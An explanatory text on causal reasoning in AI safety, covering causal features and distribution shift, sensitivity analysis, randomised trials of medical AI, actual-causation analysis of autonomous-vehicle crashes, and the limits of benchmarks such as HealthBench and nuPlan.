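Many researchers have hoped that causal knowledge would also make predictions more reliable in new places. Their argument starts from the structural equation for the outcome:

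Y ← f(parents of Y, U)

If a new hospital has different patients but the same biology, this equation stays the same, and so does the probability of Y given all its direct causes. A model that uses only those causes should still work, but one that also uses the hospital's metal markers could fail badly. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) provides some experimental support. In tests on gene activity, it found that features with a stable relationship to the target led to less severe mistakes when experimenters had altered a non-causal predictor.

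The guarantee concerns the worst case, however. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a simulation. A version with one non-causal feature is:

y = x + s × r + noise

Here x is a cause of y, r is a non-causal feature, and s describes how r relates to y. In the training data, s = 1. If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average squared errors at a new site are:

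| Value of s at the new site | Error using x and r | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causal model is better only if the relationship between r and y loses more than half its strength. With a smaller change, leaving out r discards useful information.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 real prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They split each dataset along natural divisions, such as groups of people or places, to train on some and test on others. They used published research to classify the features. For diabetes, they classified 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and past smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features included some, such as obesity, that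 might also be consequences of the disease. They considered high blood pressure, among other features, an effect of diabetes.

They trained about 42,000 models for the main results:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the best accuracy in new settings, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
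| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings | 5 of 5 |
| Special causal learning methods did no better than standard models with arguably causal features | 8 of 8 |

The model trained on causal features had a smaller drop in accuracy in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and it did so by predicting the more common answer. The causal set for that task had only 5 of the 7,491 features, so its weak performance is unsurprising. But the arguably causal set had 1,445 features and did not beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set.

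Machlanski and colleagues found that, in three of the tasks with the largest gaps, many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while the relationships for many non-causal features hardly changed. If a feature's relationship with the outcome changes from place to place, either the feature is not a cause or the dataset lacks another cause that also varies. The experiments therefore did not meet the conditions of the invariance argument. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory. They object that real datasets rarely satisfy its assumptions, and the reply from Machlanski and colleagues supports that objection as much as it answers it.

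### Why a robust agent still needs a causal model

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a theorem that at first seems to conflict with these experiments. It shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions across a large set of changes to that environment, when it knows what has changed. The model is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal, and if they fall slightly short, the model's error is at most proportional to the shortfall.

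The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to guess whether an unseen patient will have a certain side effect, and gets one point for a correct guess. A researcher wants to find p, the probability of the side effect if the patient takes a drug. The researcher tells the agent that the patient will take the drug with probability q, and that otherwise someone will prevent the side effect completely. The chance of the side effect is then q × p, so an optimal agent switches its guess from "no" to "yes" when q × p passes 0.5. If the switch happens at q = 0.625, then:

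p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

A similar test reveals the probability without the drug. If the two probabilities differ, the drug affects the risk. The researcher can reconstruct the whole causal model from the agent's decisions by repeating such tests with other variables.

Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients and has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

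The theorem is compatible with using symptoms, which are effects of a disease. A doctor who understands the causal relationships will use them for diagnosis, while allowing for a treatment that hides them. Nastl and Hardt tested the much cruder approach of deleting every feature that is not a cause. They also tested their models only on the differences that happened to exist between their datasets, whereas the theorem requires good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable. A model without any causal knowledge can cope well with mild differences and still fail when a hospital changes its treatment policy.

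The theorem also does not show that ordinary training will produce such an agent. It covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, so it excludes treatment and driving. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

Kostin and colleagues studied a practical case in which a developer has plenty of data from one population and a few labelled cases from another. In their skin cancer example, the two populations have different skin tones. Causes such as sun exposure should remain reliable predictors, but a symptom that depends on skin tone will not. A second symptom may or may not have changed. The developer can train one model with the second symptom and one without it, then use the labelled cases from the new population to choose between them.

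If the models' errors in the new population differ by Δ, reliably choosing the better model takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases. If Δ is too small for the available data, no method can choose reliably. Δ tends to be larger when the populations differ greatly, so causal knowledge helps most in those cases. A hospital that expects only slightly different patients is usually better off using all the features. Removing a feature makes more sense when engineers have a specific reason to expect its relationship with the outcome to change, as with a scanner's markers.

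### What the data cannot check

The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if the graph is right, and the data may fit several graphs equally well. In the treatment example, severity came before treatment. If staff had instead recorded severity a day after treatment, and the treatment had made patients sicker, the records would contain the same numbers. But severity would now be part of the treatment's effect, and adjusting for it would hide that harm. The raw comparison would correctly show that treatment raises the death rate from 16% to 17%. Distinguishing the two cases requires information that is not in the table of patients, such as a doctor's knowledge of when staff measured severity.

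Algorithms that try to learn the causal graph from data need additional assumptions, and they did poorly in Nastl and Hardt's experiments. One widely used method found possible causes of the outcome in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more likely a result of unemployment than a cause.

Unmeasured confounders are an even more common problem. Suppose doctors withheld a treatment from patients they thought were too frail for it, and nobody recorded frailty. Untreated patients would then die more often even if the treatment did nothing.

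Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Within each severity group in the example, untreated patients die twice as often as treated ones. If frailty is a times as common among untreated patients and multiplies the risk of death by b, the largest ratio it can produce by itself is:

ab / (a + b − 1)

With a = b = 3, this is 9/5 = 1.8, which is too small to explain a ratio of 2. With a = b = 4, it is 16/7 ≈ 2.3, which is large enough. If a and b are equal, each must be at least about 3.4 to explain the ratio.

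Judging whether a factor that strong is plausible requires medical knowledge. For comparison, severe illness was four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it multiplied the risk of death by four. A hidden factor just as strong, but more common among untreated patients, could account for the whole apparent benefit, so a careful researcher would not recommend the treatment on these records alone. Sensitivity analysis cannot show whether such a factor exists, and it cannot correct a wrong graph.

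### Randomised trials of medical AI

A randomised trial removes confounding by assigning the treatment at random. Severity, frailty and every other prior cause, including those nobody has thought of, then have no influence on who gets the treatment, so P(y | t) equals P(y | do(t)). The treatment in such a trial can be an AI system together with the people who use it.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening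 result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, without mentioning the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but does not establish that it is better.

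The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the other extra cancers found at screening would probably have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many belong to each group, and the trial did not compare deaths from breast cancer. The clearest benefit is that radiologists had 44% less reading, with no sign of a loss in accuracy. Many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

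In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital groups of software that flags suspicious chest X-rays for radiologists to read first. This should have led to earlier CT scans and lung cancer diagnoses. They switched the prioritisation on or off at random each day, analysed 93,326 X-rays and found no benefit.

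The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. For the 558 people with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in time to treatment or in how advanced the cancers were.

UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the software sped up one part of the pathway. But the hospitals had not changed the rest, and a patient whose X-ray moves to the front of one queue may still wait weeks in the next. A test of the software's accuracy could not have revealed this. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. Their trial does not show whether AI helps radiologists interpret the images, because radiologists in both groups had access to the software.

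## Finding the causes of failures and crashes

A randomised trial shows whether an AI system helps on average. After a crash, engineers need to know what caused a particular car to hit a particular truck, because the repair depends on the cause. If they rely on a correlation instead, they may make the wrong repair.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, illustrate this with a car's camera that misses some objects. The researchers work at Bosch, DLR and the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering. In their example, the camera misses fewer objects in bright scenes, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image. But scenes are often bright because the sun is out, and the camera also works better without rain or snow. The probabilities in the study give these miss rates:

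| Brightness | Misses in scenes that happen to have it | Misses if engineers set it in all weather |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

The right-hand column uses the adjustment formula, with weather as the confounder. High brightness has the lowest miss rate in the records, but imposing it would produce the highest. Gansch and colleagues calculated that adding a step that brightens images would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while a shift towards medium brightness would cut it to 5.39%. The numbers are invented and the differences are small, but in this example, acting on the correlation would make the system worse.

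### The but-for test

Under the usual counterfactual test in law, A caused a single event B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains where this test fails, and a braking failure illustrates the problem.

A car hits a stopped truck. Its camera network did not detect the truck, and its lidar-based monitor finished its check too late. If either component could have applied the brakes by itself, correcting either fault would have prevented the crash, so the counterfactual test correctly identifies both faults as causes.

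Suppose that, to avoid unnecessary braking, the designers made the car brake only when the camera and the monitor agree. Either fault is then enough to cause the crash. If the camera had been correct, the late monitor would still have prevented braking, and if the monitor had been on time, the camera error would still have prevented it. Neither fault passes the but-for test, so the test identifies no cause of the crash.

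### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles such cases, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It uses a structural causal model of the event and has three conditions:

1. The suspected cause and the crash both happened.
2. If the suspected cause had been different, the crash would not have happened, provided that certain other variables kept the values they actually had. The analyst may choose which variables to hold fixed, or hold none.
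3. No smaller part of the suspected cause meets these conditions.

In the design that requires agreement, let C = 1 stand for the camera error and M = 1 for the late monitor:

crash = max(C, M)

Changing C to 0 leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so the car still crashes, and holding M at its actual value makes no difference. Changing both to 0 prevents the crash. The cause is therefore the pair of faults, and each fault is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions also let the analyst set other variables to values they didn't actually take, so they count each fault as a cause by itself.

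Adding detail to the model can change which events count as causes. Suppose the car's log shows that the monitor works by vetoing brake requests. The monitor was running late and still using an old scan of an empty road, so it would have vetoed any request. But the camera never detected the truck, so there was no request and no veto. The analyst can now change C to 0 while holding "no veto" at its actual value. The car then brakes, so the camera error is a cause by itself. The monitor's lateness is no longer part of the cause, because without a request, a monitor running on time would not have changed the outcome.

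This is a reasonable account of what happened but a poor guide to repair. If engineers fixed only the camera, the late monitor would veto the braking next time. The verdict also depends on whether the analyst included the veto in the model. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, acknowledge that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. By 2021, when *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* appeared, philosophers and AI researchers had written dozens of papers trying to improve on this definition.

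### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), from King's College London and Rice University, address repair directly in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. They distinguish reproducing a failure, which requires a smallest set of conditions that is enough to cause it, from avoiding the failure, which requires a smallest set whose removal changes the outcome.

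In the main example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track and hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash with everything else removed. But removing only obstacle 3 from the original scene does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 changes the outcome.

With 19 obstacles, an engineer could choose from more than 500,000 sets to remove. The method first tries 50 random removals and gives each obstacle a score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest successful removal that included it. It then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and puts back any it did not need to remove.

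Yaacov and colleagues tested this on crashes in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They did not let the method remove the obstacle the car had hit, which would have been a trivial answer. On every track, the method needed fewer simulations on average than an exhaustive search, but the reduction varied widely. It took 52 simulations instead of 161 on one easy LiteRacer track, 2,305 instead of 3,169 on the hardest, and 324 instead of 340 on one MetaDrive track.

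They also used the results to find a similar scene in which the car would avoid that crash. With a limit of 400 simulations, this usually took 7 to 20 minutes per case. Random search was about as fast and succeeded just as often in LiteRacer, but it generally changed the scene more.

The obstacles do not move, and the simulations include no other source of uncertainty. Finding the exact answer is intractable for large scenes. The definition also counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome. A more basic limit is that the method treats the controller as a black box, so engineers learn which layout makes the car fail but still have to find out what is wrong with the network.

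### Causes in systems with random disturbances

For systems affected by wind or sensor noise, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, use a definition in which a cause raises the probability of failure. In one of their examples, a car tries to climb out of a valley. It fails with probability 0.345 after passing through a certain state and 0.15 without passing through it, so the state counts as a cause.

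The Michigan State University researchers also analysed a simulated F-16 whose autopilot had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. An SMT solver found a state at 1,293 feet from which the aircraft was certain to exceed its g-force limit. The aircraft had climbed quickly, and the autopilot then overcorrected. From a similar state at 1,241 feet, the probability of failure was only 19%.

Solving the full model can be slow, so the researchers first group similar states and split a group only if they cannot find a cause. On their largest F-16 model, with 13,842 states, this cut the time from about 2 hours 40 minutes to less than 7 minutes. The original simulators had no randomness, and the researchers added noise with randomly chosen probabilities, so the 19% does not estimate how turbulence would affect a real F-16.

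### From fault trees to causal Bayesian networks

Engineers also look for causes before anything has failed. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down through "and" and "or" gates to basic events. If a car with two sensors misses an object only when both sensors miss it, the tree joins the two sensor misses with an "and" gate. The standard calculation of the unwanted event's probability assumes that the basic events are independent and that each one either happens or does not.

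Heavy traffic violates the independence assumption if it makes one sensor less reliable and also hides objects from the other. A causal Bayesian network can include both effects. Its inputs are a graph of causes and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the graph and to estimate the probabilities from data. The software then sets one condition, such as heavy traffic, regardless of its usual causes, and calculates the probability that the car misses an object.

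| Condition | Misses compared with the reference condition | Overall reduction in misses if the reference condition always held |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic (reference: light) | 9.6 times | 4.6-fold |
| Distant object (reference: close) | 5.4 times | 2.3-fold |
| Largely hidden object (reference: fully visible) | 4.0 times | 2.0-fold |
| Small object (reference: normal size) | 2.7 times | 1.1-fold |

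The middle column shows how harmful a condition is when it occurs, and the right-hand column also reflects how often it occurs. Traffic ranks first in both columns. Engineers cannot remove traffic, but they can make the sensors work better in it. About 82% of its effect comes directly through the second sensor, only 2% comes through objects hidden from the first, and the rest arises when both happen together. Engineers should therefore work on the second sensor before they work on hidden objects.

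The correlation for hidden objects would have given a 2.5-fold reduction instead of 2.0, because hidden objects are more common in heavy traffic, which also impairs the other sensor. The fault tree was even less accurate. It implied that the car would never miss an object without heavy traffic, whereas a network with the same yes-or-no conditions gave a 3.6-fold reduction in missed objects.

These numbers are also invented, and Gansch and colleagues say that the approach still needs validation on a real system.

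### Replaying fatal crashes with an automated driver

Researchers can test a counterfactual about a real crash by replacing one of the drivers in a simulation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, did this for fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of whom worked at Waymo, published the results in 2021 in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*.

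An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and any recorded data, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its driving software. Because the software obeys speed limits, if it replaced a speeding driver at the same starting point, it might miss the other vehicle simply by arriving later. To prevent this, Waymo adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. It ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

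| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected action started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score in the first row is less informative than it looks, because most of those drivers had run a red light, turned without enough of a gap or drifted out of their lane, and the software is designed not to do these things. The sample also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any that only an automated car would cause, such as a crash after a software fault. Scanlon and colleagues caution that the results are not a comprehensive estimate of the system's effect on safety.

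Some of the original drivers were impaired, so the same team also compared the software with a model of an attentive, sober human. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) analysed the 16 conflicts in which Waymo's software had to brake or steer urgently. The software avoided 12 crashes and reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The two-crash difference is small, but the software did better on injury risk in every case.

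The human model, which Waymo calls NIEON, starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. The comparison therefore measures only reactions and evasive manoeuvres. It cannot show whether a careful person would have avoided the conflict by slowing down earlier.

### Assumptions that decide the answer

This limitation became important in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the child ran into the road between two stopped vehicles and had minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

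Waymo said that its car had slowed to less than 6 mph before the impact and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If that driver also approaches at 17 mph, the comparison is little help in judging whether that speed was sensible.

A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Suppose the attentive driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver approached at 17 mph and hit the child at 14 mph, the car must have been about 8.9 metres away when the child appeared. At 12 mph, the same driver would have stopped within 7.4 metres and would not have hit the child.

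Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a model it developed with TU Delft. ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a danger and slows down before a conflict begins. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can test the model's assumptions about careful driving.

The other big assumption in the Chandler simulations is that the other driver never reacts. Scanlon and colleagues consider this generally conservative because real drivers often try to avoid a crash. But in all four crashes that the software made less severe but did not prevent, another vehicle had turned left across the Waymo car's path. A turning driver who sped up might have cleared the lane in time, while one who braked in alarm might have stopped directly in front of the Waymo car. The simulations also could not show whether hard braking would have caused a different crash behind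 the car, because the surrounding traffic was mostly unknown.

Waymo had faced the same problem when it simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. Of the 47 contacts it reported for 2019, 29 occurred only in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges that such simulations can show what could have happened but not exactly what would have. It suggests giving probabilities for a range of human responses instead of a single outcome.

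Researchers can reduce the guesswork by restarting the simulation from a later point. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) goes back only as far as the car's minimum reaction time, because an earlier restart could produce a completely different course of events. This leaves less time for other people's behaviour to change, but it cannot show whether earlier caution would have helped. Researchers can also model people better. CrashSim, a simulator presented in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), includes the stages in which people become aware of a risk and respond to it. It reproduces the timing of these stages in real crashes more closely than competing methods.

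### Missing controls and organisational causes

Established accident analysis covers more than the vehicle. In the systems-theoretic approach, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accidents happen because a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. The controllers include software, operators, managers and regulators. Analysts use one version of the method, STPA, to look for hazards in advance, and another, CAST, to examine past accidents. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends STPA.

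An analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. For each controller, the analyst asks whether a necessary action was missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon, and why its behaviour seemed reasonable at the time. In the braking failure, the analyst might find that nobody had tested the monitor with the car's computer under full load. Perhaps the camera team had installed a larger network without having to tell the monitor team, and no manager was responsible for reading the logs that showed slow checks.

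A graph containing only the camera, the monitor and the brakes would reveal none of this, because the analysis cannot identify a cause that the model leaves out. This is a serious objection to causal graphs. An analyst can add a variable for the missing test, but its equation is hard to write, because nobody can rerun a company the way engineers rerun a simulated car thousands of times, to see whether the test would have taken place under a different manager or whether anyone would have acted on the result.

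Organisations also have feedback loops, as when an incident leads to a new rule that changes how people work. Halpern's definition excludes such loops. An analyst can avoid them by using a separate variable for each point in time, but must then justify an equation for each added variable.

Systems-theoretic methods do not estimate how much each missing control mattered. Gansch and colleagues argue that existing safety analyses of systems with AI are either too abstract or rest on assumptions that the systems cannot meet. Systems-theoretic methods and causal models work better together. Engineers can use the control analysis to choose which variables to include in the causal model, then use the model to test those they can measure or simulate.

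A simulator could test whether a slower approach would have spared the child in the Santa Monica crash. Investigators would have to examine Waymo's decisions to learn why its software allowed a speed of 17 mph beside a queue of cars during the morning drop-off. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

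## Shared tests and benchmarks

The Santa Monica investigation can explain why one car hit one child. It cannot show whether another company's car would have done better, because the other car was never in that situation. A shared test puts different systems in the same situation on purpose. A good one has five parts:

- a defined task, such as finding the corners of a runway in an image
- common data or scenarios, so every system faces the same difficulties
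- a scoring rule that the organisers fix in advance
- hidden test items, which developers cannot train on
- someone independent to run it

A benchmark needs only the first three, and many well-known ones have only those. In the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, the organisers also run every tool themselves, though participants propose many of the tests.

### Testing a model and testing a system

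The National Academies committee distinguishes "learner-centric" evaluation, which tests a trained model, from "application-centric" evaluation, which tests the whole system where people will use it. For a runway detector, learner-centric evaluation measures errors on stored images, while application-centric evaluation counts how many approaches go wrong when pilots fly them with the camera and the monitor.

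The committee found that machine-learning researchers had mostly studied whether models work in expected conditions. Researchers had recently begun to study mild departures from those conditions, but had largely ignored recovery from unexpected ones. They had hardly explored how to evaluate whole systems, especially those already in service.

Much of this is because system tests take more time and resources than model tests. A researcher anywhere can repeat a model test overnight with a data file and some computing. A system test needs a working hospital or an aircraft, may take months, and gives results that depend partly on the staff and the site. Those results also go out of date. The committee warns that small changes to the data, settings or surroundings can have very large effects on behaviour, so an update may require retesting.

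### A sepsis model at other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that had no part in building it. The best-known failure involves a model that repeatedly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

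In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight of them to find one case.

One external test is not enough either. Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network. In 2024, another Michigan team found that the model did no better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. It had apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the X-ray networks relied on chest drains.

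Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. This should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has its own version, so a test at one is weaker evidence of how well the model works at another.

### HealthBench

Medical language models are harder to score because their answers are free text. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria from 262 physicians, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* page. A second language model checks each answer against the criteria. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, and an answer loses points for harmful statements.

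Suppose a user describes chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The physicians might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 4 points each for five smaller things, such as using plain language. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 20 of 30 points, or 67%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these scores, adjusted for the length of the answers:

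| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several physicians agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The Consensus version of HealthBench no longer separates these models. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is also close to its "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences come mostly from the test itself. It recommends the Professional version for comparing the best models.

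On that version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. OpenAI wrote the test, ran it on its rivals' models and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. It also corrected its own model's score from 63.4 to 64.7 after finding a configuration error. An independent organiser could make similar mistakes, but would not have a product in the ranking.

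### When people use the models

HealthBench gives the model a ready-made conversation, whereas in real use a worried person has to decide what to type. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an experiment led by the University of Oxford, measured how much this matters. Doctors wrote ten scenarios. According to Reuters (2026), these ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. Participants had to name a likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

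| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group, who mostly searched online or relied on their own judgement.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three problems. People often did not know what information the model needed, slightly different questions got very different answers, and many answers mixed good advice with bad. The models avoided the first problem when tested alone because they received the doctors' full description. The researchers also tried simulated patients, which are much cheaper than human participants, but these did not predict the failures either.

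The table also shows that, even with the full description, the models chose the wrong next step in more than 40% of cases. For a person with a bleed on the brain, going to hospital matters more than naming the condition, so the 94.9% rate for naming conditions was not the best guide to safety.

The experiment is limited because the participants were not ill and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but higher benchmark scores do not establish this. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gives some reason for caution about newer models even without human users. It tested how well each chatbot judged the urgency of psychiatric cases at four levels, with 28 answers per level. GPT-4o was right 42.0% of the time, GPT-5 45.5% and the later GPT-5.4 42.9%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

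Measured rates of triage failure also depend on how researchers ask the question, as the title of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) indicates. For example, a chatbot that must choose one of four multiple-choice answers cannot ask how long a symptom has lasted.

Results can be better when the user is a clinician. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, which HIT Consultant (2026) describes as covering routine primary care. An assistant based on GPT-4o checked clinicians' decisions as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups, so the study is stronger evidence that the assistant reduces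 clinicians' errors than that it improves patients' health. The same model had failed to help the public in the Oxford experiment, so a benchmark score for GPT-4o alone could not have predicted both results.

### Driving scenarios and track tests

Road testing depends on scenarios because ordinary driving is mostly uneventful. Engineers start with a description, such as a child running out from behind parked cars. They choose a range for each variable, then pick specific values to test. Nine car speeds, five running speeds and ten distances give 450 tests. Adding four light conditions and three kinds of weather raises the total to 5,400.

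A test track can cover only a small part of this. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars' safety with up to five stars, has a version of the child scenario in which a child-sized dummy crosses from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h. Its protocols for braking behind another car have used random sampling to handle the number of combinations. The manufacturer submits predicted results for a whole grid of speeds and positions, and Euro NCAP tests some of them. If the car earns 90% of the predicted points in those tests, Euro NCAP reduces the score for the entire grid to 90% of the prediction. The manufacturer knows every possible test but not which ones Euro NCAP will run, so it gains little by preparing for only a few.

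This protects the test only within the grid. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared crash records for cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes overall, but the rate was no different on unlit roads at night. Track tests at the time took place in daylight, and IIHS then added a night test. In 2025, its researchers found that two of the three cars they tested had particular trouble detecting a dummy wearing reflective strips like those road workers wear.

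### Replayed and reactive traffic

Simulators make thousands of scenarios affordable, but the result depends on what the other traffic does. nuPlan, a benchmark that the self-driving company Motional built from human driving in four cities, can score a planner (the software that chooses a car's path) in three ways:

- **Matching the recording.** The planner proposes a path at each moment, and the score measures how close it is to the one the human took. The planner never actually drives.
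- **Replayed traffic.** The planner drives, while every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may drive straight into it.
- **Reactive traffic.** The planner drives, and the other vehicles adjust their speed to avoid hitting the vehicle in front.

In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues at the University of Tübingen compared several planners. All scores are out of 100.

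| Planner | Matching the recording | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small learned model | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| A decades-old style of car-following rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 options and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best matching score of the three planners, even though it received no information about other vehicles. Its only inputs were the centre line of its lane and its own recent motion. These are enough to predict most of what a human driver does next, so matching a recording is a poor measure of driving. The same weakness let a network at a red light score 99.7% by repeating its last action.

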